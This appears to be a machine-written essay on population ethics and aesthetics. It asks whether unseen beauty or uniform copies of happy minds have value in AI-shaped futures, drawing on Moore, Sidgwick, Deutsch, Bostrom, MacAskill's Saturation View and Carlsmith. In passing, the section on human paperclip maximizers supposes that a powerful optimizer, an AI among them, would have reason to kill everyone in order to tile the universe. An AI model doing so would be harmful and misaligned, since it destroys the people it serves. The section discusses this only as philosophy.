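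In a review of *Functional Beauty*, Stephanie Ross explains that Parsons and Carlson recognize other kinds of functional beauty too. A thing can be elegant because it achieves its purpose simply, a quality people also admire in mathematical proofs. It can also please by having a feature unusual for its type, as when a heavy industrial crane looks delicate.

An efficient AI's works would do well by these standards. A solar collector a thousandth of a millimetre thick has almost nothing it doesn't need, and a swarm of them around a star would be far more delicate for its size than any crane. On this theory, efficiency can itself be a source of beauty, despite the worry in the LessWrong reply that efficient behaviour might be boring. But the theory concerns how things look to someone who knows what they are for, so it doesn't imply that an unseen swarm has value.

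Parsons and Carlson define an artefact's proper function as whatever earlier examples did that satisfied a want in the marketplace and so led people to make more of them. This distinguishes what a shovel is for from its other uses, such as propping open a door. Ross asks how the definition applies to something completely new. An AI's first swarm of collectors would have no predecessors, and an AI that ruled alone might have no marketplace. But the definition is easy to adapt. The collectors around the AI's thousandth star would exist because earlier ones had supplied power, so supplying power would be their function.

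Wittingslow argues that one object can have several proper functions. Parsons and Carlson think high-heeled shoes look badly suited to walking, but at the court of Louis XIV they also displayed status, partly by showing that the wearer did not need to walk. If AIs carved moons to impress their rivals, the carvings might similarly look excellent as displays even though they would look absurd as mines.

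None of this depends on whether the job is worth doing, and a paperclip factory could look perfectly suited to making paperclips. Paris (2025), in *Design and Value*, thinks this is a fault in the theory. He argues that what an object is for affects our pleasure in it as much as its form does, and that beautiful design shows care for people. On his view, a factory that fills a dead galaxy with paperclips might be very well designed for its purpose without being beautiful. He also thinks this kind of beauty can be invisible, as in software and proofs, which would matter in a civilization that existed mostly as software.

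Bauhn (2025), in *Moralizing Beauty*, answers that Paris has reduced judgements of beauty to moral judgements. Bauhn thinks people can be mistaken about right and wrong but not about what they find beautiful. He also doubts that fitness for a purpose makes a thing beautiful, since we can see that a pig's snout is good for rooting in the ground without finding it beautiful. Sauchelli (2012), in *Functional beauty, architecture, and morality*, asks in his subtitle whether a concentration camp could be beautiful. He argues that if functional beauty makes sense at all, there is some reason to think that moral defects in buildings can have aesthetic merits.

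Making endless paperclips is pointless but not necessarily cruel, and pointless things can still be beautiful. People enjoy marble runs and machines that take forty steps to butter a slice of toast. Whether something seems beautiful also depends on how much of the system one considers. A solar collector works the same way whether it powers a hospital or a paperclip factory, so a visitor could admire it before learning what the power was for. Paris is probably right that the discovery would ruin the pleasure for many people, but it would not show that they had been wrong to find the collector beautiful.

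### Whether alien minds would see the same beauty

In "Why are Flowers Beautiful?", a chapter of *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch argues that some beauty is objective, so any sufficiently clever mind could discover it, as it could discover prime numbers. If he is right, even an AI that had never learned from humans might recognize such beauty. OnFiction (2012), a blog on the psychology of fiction, discusses his argument.

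Flowers evolved to attract insects, so it is surprising that humans like them too. The Independent's review of *The Beginning of Infinity* explains Deutsch's answer. Members of one species can communicate easily. A single chemical, even an arbitrary one, is enough to bring a moth to its mate because the two evolved together as one species. Plants and insects lack this shared inheritance, so Deutsch thinks flowers attract insects through standards of beauty that do not belong to any one species, such as colour harmonies, graded curves and symmetry with slight variations. Humans respond to the same standards. If he is right, minds from another planet might too.

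Deutsch also compares art to science. He thinks good explanations and good pieces of music are both hard to vary, because changing any detail would spoil them. The reviewer of *The Beginning of Infinity* in Physics Today found this interesting but was not fully convinced. Reading Proust nearly stopped Virginia Woolf from writing, and OnFiction argues that such a reaction makes no sense unless beauty is objective. But Woolf could have despaired of meeting a standard that only human readers share.

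Bayesian Investor Blog (2012) argues that Deutsch's theory fails his own test, because his description of objective beauty is too easy to change to fit any evidence. For example, carrion flowers attract flies by looking and smelling like rotting meat. Deutsch could say that these flowers imitate a signal flies already respond to, but then he needs a way to tell in advance which flowers should be beautiful. Bees and humans are also distant relatives whose nervous systems may pick out some of the same patterns, so their shared liking for flowers is weak evidence about what an AI would like.

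Even if Deutsch is right, an AI could recognize beauty without wanting it, just as an art dealer can judge paintings expertly and care only about the money. Mole (2016), in *Real Objective Beauty*, resists the view that people who pursue beauty are just indulging one taste among others. If beauty has a value of its own, an AI that ignored it would be missing something, but that would not make the AI care about beauty.

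Showing that beauty is objective would not settle the dispute between Moore and Sidgwick either. Moore's later essay *The Conception of Intrinsic Value* (1922) distinguishes objective value from intrinsic value. If beauty is objective, "this is beautiful" does more than report somebody's attitude, but it does not follow that a beautiful thing is good whatever its circumstances. Sidgwick thought that people who call beauty objective usually mean only that one standard is valid for all minds. Deutsch's conclusion is compatible with this, so beauty could be the same for every mind in the universe and still have no value where there are no minds.

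However, the flowers raise a difficulty for Yudkowsky. *Value is Fragile* argues that valuable things appear because something that values them acts to create them, but flowers became beautiful even though nothing that valued beauty planned them. Similarly, an AI that wanted the attention of strangers with whom it shared no code might make beautiful things just because they attracted that attention, though it would have no reason to make more of them than it needed.

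### One future, several verdicts

One claim that came up in *Why No Interesting Unaligned Singularity?* is that interesting things are worth having even if nobody takes an interest in them. Moore took the same position about beautiful things in 1903. The participant who had been asked about the word "interesting" meant something else, that beings like us might outlive us and "carry the torch of our values into that future", which requires somebody to be there.

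Suppose a machine with no experiences carves a thousand moons as finely as any cathedral and maintains them for a billion years. In one version of this future, only the machine and its carvings remain. In a second, there are also ten billion artificial minds in sealed rooms under the carvings, each alone and mildly content, and none of them ever sees the carvings. In a third, there are instead just a thousand travellers, much like humans, who spend their lives exploring the moons together and love what they find.

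| What has value | Machine alone | Ten billion contented minds | A thousand travellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty itself, as well as its enjoyment (Moore's two worlds) | A little | A little for the beauty, perhaps some for the pleasure | The same for the beauty, and much more for the enjoyment |
| Happiness (Sidgwick) | None | Probably the most | Some |
| Mainly affection and the enjoyment of real beauty (Moore's later view) | Almost none | Very little per mind, or none | A great deal per traveller |
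| Beings who carry on human values (the 2022 reply) | None | Some, because they are happy | Probably the most |

The surfaces of the moons look the same in all three versions. Someone who cares only about happiness should probably choose the contented minds, since there are ten million of them for every traveller. On Moore's later view, the travellers are the better choice only if each contented mind has less than a ten-millionth of a traveller's value. He might have accepted that, because he thought pleasure by itself might have no value.

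The accounts also disagree about whether the carvings matter. For Sidgwick, they make no difference to the contented minds and matter to the travellers only because they give pleasure. On Moore's later view, they are worth almost nothing until someone admires them. The admirers would need very few resources, since a thousand human bodies, at 100 watts each, use about as much power as a family car's engine produces.

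## Whether sameness makes a future worse

Suppose the ten billion contented minds beneath the carved moons are all exactly alike, and each has the same pleasant thoughts at the same moment. They live alone in sealed rooms, so none of them would notice. Nobody suffers or is bored. Someone who measures a future by its happiness will find nothing missing, but many people feel that something has gone wrong.

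### Adding up happy lives

On the additive view, the value of a population is the sum of the welfare in it. The philosopher Elliott Thornley, who calls this the Total View, explains that each person's welfare is a number, positive for a good life, negative for a bad one and zero for a life that is neither. Nothing else about the lives matters, so a second copy of a happy life adds exactly as much as the first.

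Variety therefore tends to waste resources. If a star can power a billion artificial minds and the best design has a welfare of 100, a billion minds of that design have a total welfare of 100 billion. If half of them instead have other designs, with an average welfare of 99, the total falls by 500 million, which is as bad as losing five million of the best lives. An AI that wanted the largest total would therefore fill space with copies of the best design. Writers on the subject call the ideal product "hedonium", an imagined material that generates as much pleasure as possible from each unit of matter and energy.

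*The Saturation View* (Forethought, 2026), a draft by the philosopher William MacAskill that grew out of work with Christian Tarsney, shows that this preference for copies does not depend on adding up welfare. It compares two worlds of equal size. In Variety, everyone has an excellent life and hardly any two lives are alike. In Homogeneity, everyone is a copy of the happiest person in Variety. If everyone in Variety were raised to the welfare of its happiest member while their ways of life stayed as different as before, some people would gain and nobody would lose, so this seems to be an improvement. But the improved world has the same welfare levels as Homogeneity. If only welfare levels matter, the two are equally good, and Homogeneity is therefore better than the original Variety. The draft avoids this conclusion by accepting both steps only when the amount of variety stays the same.

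Welfare might also depend on who else exists. A commenter on MacAskill's responses to comments on *The Saturation View* suggested that friendship may be part of a good life, and that friendship with one's own clone might be worth less. If so, an AI that maximized welfare would have to make communities of different people and copy those. The commenter found a universe of copied, improved Earths much less troubling than one of copied individuals. Copying communities or Earths is still tiling, but with a larger and richer repeated unit.

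### Human paperclip maximizers

Human goals could also make the future dull. In *Being nicer than Clippy*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith remarks that the paperclip maximizer (nicknamed "Clippy") looks a lot like a total utilitarian, who wants the largest sum of welfare. Each wants to fill the universe with its favourite pattern. Given enough power, each would also have a reason to kill everyone, because human bodies are an inefficient way to produce either paperclips or pleasure. More appealing patterns have the same problem. Yudkowsky wants a future full of what he calls "Fun", but the atoms in existing people could probably be rearranged to produce more of that too.

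Carlsmith thinks people should differ from Clippy by giving some weight to what others want, even when they don't share those wants. He imagines a community of kind, law-abiding humans who spend their spare money on paperclips. A liberal society would leave them alone, as it does stamp collectors. He also imagines a visitor waking up among peaceful aliens who neither suffer nor feel much happiness and devote everything to paperclips. He finds it very plausible that the visitor should mostly let them carry on, even if the visitor would much prefer something more fun. So a person can think a future dull without thinking anyone has the right to seize it and make it more interesting.

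In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith applies Yudkowsky's argument about the fragility of value to humans, whose moralities can also agree in ordinary situations but diverge when someone pursues them to extremes. Carlsmith quotes the blogger Scott Alexander's observation that utilitarians and religious believers agree about giving to charity and not robbing the poor. At the extremes, the utilitarian morality would fill the universe with "rats on heroin", and the religious one would have people sing hymns forever inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone.

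Even two utilitarians might disagree slightly about what perfect pleasure is. Carlsmith calls their two versions hedonium-1 and hedonium-2. If value is as fragile as Yudkowsky suggests, each should think a universe filled with the other's version is little better than one filled with paperclips. Some of Carlsmith's friends also endorse futures that Yudkowsky uses as examples of disaster, such as repeating one ideal experience forever.

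Carlsmith thinks a great many people would produce something far better than paperclips, and he doesn't conclude that humans are paperclip maximizers to one another. But he warns that nobody has shown that human values would converge if people thought about them for long enough. His argument is most persuasive as a test of the fragility claim. If small differences between humans are tolerable, small differences between humans and AIs might be too. And if human wants level off once people have enough of something, he asks why developers couldn't give an AI wants that level off too.

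### Muzak and potatoes

People's dislike of a uniform future may partly be a dislike of low-quality lives. Parfit's *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life* combines the two in a problem for the additive view, which ranks populations by their total welfare. Ten billion people with a welfare of 100 each have a total of one trillion, but two trillion people with a welfare of 1 each have twice that. Continuing in this way leads to what he calls Z, an enormous population of people whose lives are barely worth living. They never suffer, but "all they have is muzak and potatoes". (Muzak is bland recorded music played in shops.) The additive view ranks Z above a smaller population of very happy people. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion.

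Livermore (2024), in *Valuing Diversity*, suspects that Z, Parfit's imagined world of a vast number of people with lives barely worth living, seems repugnant partly because readers imagine its inhabitants as all alike. He cites the philosopher David Heyd, who wrote of a world "swarming" with such people, a word usually used for insects. To separate sameness from low quality, Livermore compares a Small World, where 100,000 people have fulfilling and varied lives, with a much larger Big World, whose lives are just as varied but have more setbacks and fewer happy moments. He doubts that it is obviously repugnant to prefer Big World. Parfit pointed out that a life can be barely worth living because its ecstasies only just make up for its agonies, but he gave the people in Z drab lives instead, and that drabness may be part of why Z seems repugnant.

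If we make the identical minds under the moons blissful instead of mildly content, they become the opposite case, in which each life is as good as it can be and only variety is missing.

### Whether a copy adds any experience

One could object to the copies by denying that they add any happiness. In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) considers two brains in exactly the same state. According to the thesis he calls Duplication, they have two experiences that feel the same, while according to Unification, they share a single experience. If Unification were true, ten billion identical minds would contain no more happiness than one, and even an AI that simply added up welfare would have a reason to make its minds different.

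Bostrom argues for Duplication. Suppose somebody plans to copy a brain that is in severe pain. If Unification were true, making the copy would cause no additional pain, so it would not be wrong for that reason. The universe may also be infinite, in which case every possible state of a human brain probably occurs somewhere already. Unification would then imply that nobody can ever cause a new pain or pleasure. Whether your brain produced any experience would also depend on the brains of distant strangers. It might start producing experience at 10:32 tonight, when it entered a state that no other brain had ever been in, and stop at 10:34.

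These are good reasons to count each copy separately. Unification would not guarantee much variety anyway. MacAskill notes that it discounts only exact copies, so an AI could make every mind count in full again by giving one background object a different shade in each mind's experience.

Counting minds is not always simple, however. Bostrom imagines a computer that runs a conscious mind, then splits every wire and component in half lengthwise with a sheet of insulation, leaving two computers that run the same mind. He thinks the second stream of experience appears when the insulation goes in, because the two halves could then work independently. He argues that if the insulation is imperfect, there can be a fractional number of experiences. An AI that wanted as much happiness as possible might therefore put a lot of effort into dividing its hardware into the thinnest computers that would still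 work, all running the same mind.

### Giving copies less weight

Someone can accept that a copy has a real experience and still think it improves the world less than something new would. A simple way to express this view is to score each kind of life by the square root of the number of people who live it, then add up the scores. In the table, every life has a welfare of 1.

| Future | Additive score | Square-root score |
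|---|---|---|
| A million copies of one life | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| A thousand kinds of life, with a hundred people living each | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| A hundred million copies of one life | 100,000,000 | 10,000 |

The additive view ranks the million copies above the thousand kinds, but the square-root rule ranks them far below. Under that rule, adding one more copy to the million raises the score by only about 0.0005, while the first life of a new kind raises it by 1, as much as 2,001 more copies would.

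An AI that maximized this score would make at least some of every kind of good life it could think of, rather than fill the future with one kind, because each extra life of the same kind would add less to the score. It would still make more of the better kinds. If each kind's score were multiplied by how good the life is, and all lives used the same resources, the AI would make a quarter as many lives of a kind half as good as the best.

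But with the square root, enough copies can outweigh any fixed amount of variety, as the last row shows. Forethought's theory rules this out by limiting how much each kind of life can contribute. In the theory, all possible experiences are arranged like a colour wheel, with similar ones close together. Each happy experience lights up its own spot and the area around it, and each spot has a maximum brightness.

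A simplified version of the theory has nine kinds of experience, arranged in a three-by-three grid. If *x* is the amount of welfare shining on a square, the square's brightness is

*x*/(*x* + 1)

so it is 0.5 when *x* is 1, 0.75 when *x* is 3 and 0.99 when *x* is 99. Most kinds also light the squares that touch theirs, including those at the corners. Copies of a single kind can therefore light at most six squares, and the world's score stays below 6 however many copies there are. A world with every kind of experience can get close to 9. In the full theory, there would be trillions of trillions of kinds and each would light only a tiny area, so a universe of copies would get almost none of the possible value.

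The ceiling matters only when numbers are enormous. MacAskill thinks that a second "bliss-clone" adds almost as much value as the first. His theory would therefore make little difference to most decisions today, but it would matter a great deal to an AI deciding what to do with a galaxy.

### Reasons to want variety for its own sake

Livermore imagines a civilization that settles space by sending out ships, each of which grows a colony of a million people from frozen embryos. The Identical Plan uses the same million embryos on every ship, while the Unique Plan gives each ship a different population. The Identical Plan is easier, so it produces more colonies. But a mixture of populations is more likely to survive surprises, and colonists might lose heart if they knew that other people were living nearly the same lives elsewhere. Livermore removes these practical reasons for the Unique Plan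 by supposing that the Identical Plan still produces more surviving colonies and that the colonists don't mind. He still sees some reason to prefer the Unique Plan. The only variety he values is variety of experience, so unlike Moore he sees no moral difference between a beautiful world and an ugly one if nobody ever lives in either.

Forethought imagines people who could live for an extraordinarily long time and either repeat their single best moment or have a wide range of wonderful experiences. Most would probably choose the range, even if they were guaranteed never to feel bored. Forethought argues that if variety is good within a life, it may also be good across lives. It adds that the first carving of Michelangelo's *David* seems to matter more than the thousandth replica, and that reaching the South Pole was a greater achievement the first time.

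The post *Population ethics and the value of variety* makes a similar appeal on a larger scale. It suggests that people find it hard to care much more about a hundred identical copies of our universe than about one, but would be delighted to hear of a hundred good universes that differed in interesting ways.

If these intuitions are right, the strangeness of AI minds could be an advantage as long as their lives were good, whereas most of the comparisons earlier in the debate treat closeness to humans as desirable. MacAskill notes that even a future of joyful and very diverse human lives might achieve only a small fraction of the possible value if it contained no alien or artificial ways of living. Livermore likewise sees conscious AIs' potential to experience the world in new ways as a point in their favour, though he thinks other risks could outweigh it.

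### What counts as a kind

The square-root rule is only as reliable as its list of kinds, because changing the list can reverse the ranking without changing anyone's life. If someone looks more closely at the million copies and finds slight differences that divide them into a hundred kinds of 10,000, their score rises from 1,000 to 10,000. If someone also decides that the thousand kinds of life are only ten, with 10,000 people in each, their score falls from 10,000 to 1,000.

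Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom* illustrates the same difficulty with imagined aliens. Some consider a change in the shade of a pixel a real novelty, and their civilization would bore us. Others might have stricter standards for novelty than ours, and would look at one day in the life of one human and never bother with the rest of us.

Livermore tries to avoid drawing sharp lines by measuring distances. A species count treats two kinds of ant the same as an ant and a monkey, since each pair contains two species, but a distance measure can show that the second pair differs more. People can easily agree that a horse's experience is closer to a cat's than to an octopus's, but putting a number on either gap is much harder. Forethought accepts that its measure may have no independent basis. One defence it offers is that the measure just describes which variety is worth having, and that people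 should choose it to fit their considered moral judgements.

Some critics are suspicious of that freedom. To avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, Forethought assumes that barely good experiences come in only a limited range of kinds. A commenter on the forum version of *The Saturation View* called this an "ad hoc mathematical patch", since barely good lives might be just as varied as excellent ones. Forethought replies that some experiences, such as creative insight, don't seem to exist in a barely pleasant form. That is plausible for insight, but it leaves open how many kinds of mild pleasure there might be.

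Whether we count experiences or whole lives also matters. Livermore imagines three people, Abe, Betty and Caleb, and three equally good experiences, X, Y and Z. In one world, all three have X, then Y, then Z. In another, Abe has X, Y and Z, Betty has X, Y and Y, and Caleb has X, Z and Z. Each experience occurs three times in both worlds, so the square-root rule gives both about 5.2 if we count experiences. If we count lives, the first world contains three copies of one life and scores 1.7, while the second contains three different lives and scores 3.

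Livermore leans towards lives, because the experiences within a life are so closely connected that they are hard to separate. Forethought leans towards experiences, which makes some repetitive futures look better. On that view, a galaxy full of copies of one long and adventurous life would be much better than a galaxy that repeated a single moment, because it would contain many different experiences.

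### Why a double should matter less

A happy person does not become less happy because somebody just like them lives in another galaxy. Thornley raised this point against *The Saturation View*. As MacAskill reports it, moving from Homogeneity to Variety makes some people's lives worse and nobody's better.

*The reified referent*, a 2026 reply on the same forum, makes the objection more precise with an example of two people in sealed rooms who will never hear of each other. In one world, both eat a wonderful meal. In the other, one of them has an equally pleasant foot massage instead. Neither person has any reason to prefer one world to the other. According to the post, the varied world can seem better only if we imagine an observer who sees both rooms and would be bored by seeing the same meal twice.

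But adding up welfare also requires someone to look at both rooms, because nobody feels the sum. The post admits that this reply is puzzling, and answers that the additive view counts only things that people feel, whereas variety is a relation that nobody feels. Inequality between the sealed rooms would also be an unfelt relation, so anyone who cares about it can't dismiss variety just because nobody feels it.

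MacAskill himself replies that a person who chooses a varied life also gives some of their moments less than the best possible experience, and that this gives no grounds for complaint. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the varied moments all belong to one person, who can be glad of them all, while the two people in the sealed rooms are not parts of any one person who could benefit from the variety.

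The objection is more serious when the people already exist. In another of Livermore's cases, a doctor can save either a small group with a rare culture or an equal number of people from a large, uniform one. Suppose each group numbers 100 and the uniform culture has a million members, all of whom count as one kind. By the square-root rule, losing the small group would lower the total by 10 points, and losing 100 members of the large culture would lower it by about 0.05. The rare group would be worth 200 times as much, which is hard to reconcile with treating people equally. Livermore thinks equal respect might decide such a case, and that variety could have more influence over decisions about who will come to exist. This restriction seems sensible because it would let an AI consider variety when designing new minds without letting it neglect people for being ordinary.

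Discounting is also compatible with a principle that sometimes seems to rule it out. Reducing Suffering's *Which Computations Do I Care About?* proposes that if you could not tell from the inside which of two brains was yours, both minds should have equal moral weight. The square-root rule can satisfy this by giving every copy the same reduced weight, though that weight falls as the number of copies grows.

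If extra copies of a happy experience add less and less value, extra copies of an agony might add less and less harm. Torturing someone would then matter very little in a world that already contained enough similar torture. Forethought considers this the strongest argument against its theory. Livermore would count all suffering in full, however common it is. But if the total value of good experiences is limited and the total badness of suffering is not, preventing even a tiny chance of vast suffering can outweigh every good thing a civilization might do, which Forethought also finds hard to accept.

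An infinite universe would also be a problem for this view, much as it was for Unification. If infinitely many beings have already had every kind of happiness, each kind may already contribute as much value as it can, and nothing anyone does would make the universe better. Forethought leans towards a version in which each additional happy life still adds an infinitely small amount of value. This would at least let people choose the better of two otherwise equal actions.

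### Whether novelty is a human taste

A simpler explanation is that people dislike Homogeneity because they imagine living there and getting bored. Another commenter on *The Saturation View* argued that this counts boredom twice. Everyone in the example is perfectly happy, so the welfare figures already include any harm from boredom, but readers cannot keep their own feelings from affecting their judgment. MacAskill can reply that he would still want variety in his own life even if he were certain never to be bored. The commenter doubts that anyone can imagine that certainty, because nothing in human experience resembles it.

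Bostrom's book *Deep Utopia* (2024) asks what people would do if technology solved all their practical problems. Bayesian Investor's review, also titled *Deep Utopia* (2024), says many of the book's pages discuss whether very long lives and astronomical populations would use up the opportunities to be interesting. The reviewer was left confused about what kind of interestingness they valued. Bostrom predicts that objective interestingness will probably peak around the arrival of superintelligence and eventually fall below that of even stagnant periods of history, because the most important discoveries may already have been made. But he thinks we should ask how good a utopia is to live in, not how interesting it is to look at. From the inside, a life full of discoveries is just as absorbing if someone in another galaxy has made the same ones. Bostrom also urges readers not to dismiss permanent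 artificial bliss too quickly, as Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* notes.

Some people don't seem to want much novelty even in their own lives. A commenter on *In Praise of Boredom* defended people who happily replay *Mario Kart*, and noted that plenty of people never tire of bowling, though it is much simpler than handball. Giving such people ever more elaborate games would waste energy. The commenter suggested dividing resources equally between them and people who need constant novelty. The bowlers could then make their half last much longer than the novelty-seekers, who would use theirs up on increasingly complicated fun.

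These examples are good evidence that tastes differ, but weaker evidence that variety has no value of its own. Someone who wants to bowl forever may still be sorry that everyone else will be bowling too. Even if the taste for novelty is just a human quirk, an AI that gave people what they wanted would have to provide for those who have it as well as those who don't. MacAskill worries about a different case, in which everybody freely chooses the same best life. He suggests that people who valued variety might then agree to live differently from one another, much as people agree to pay for a public park that none of them would build alone.
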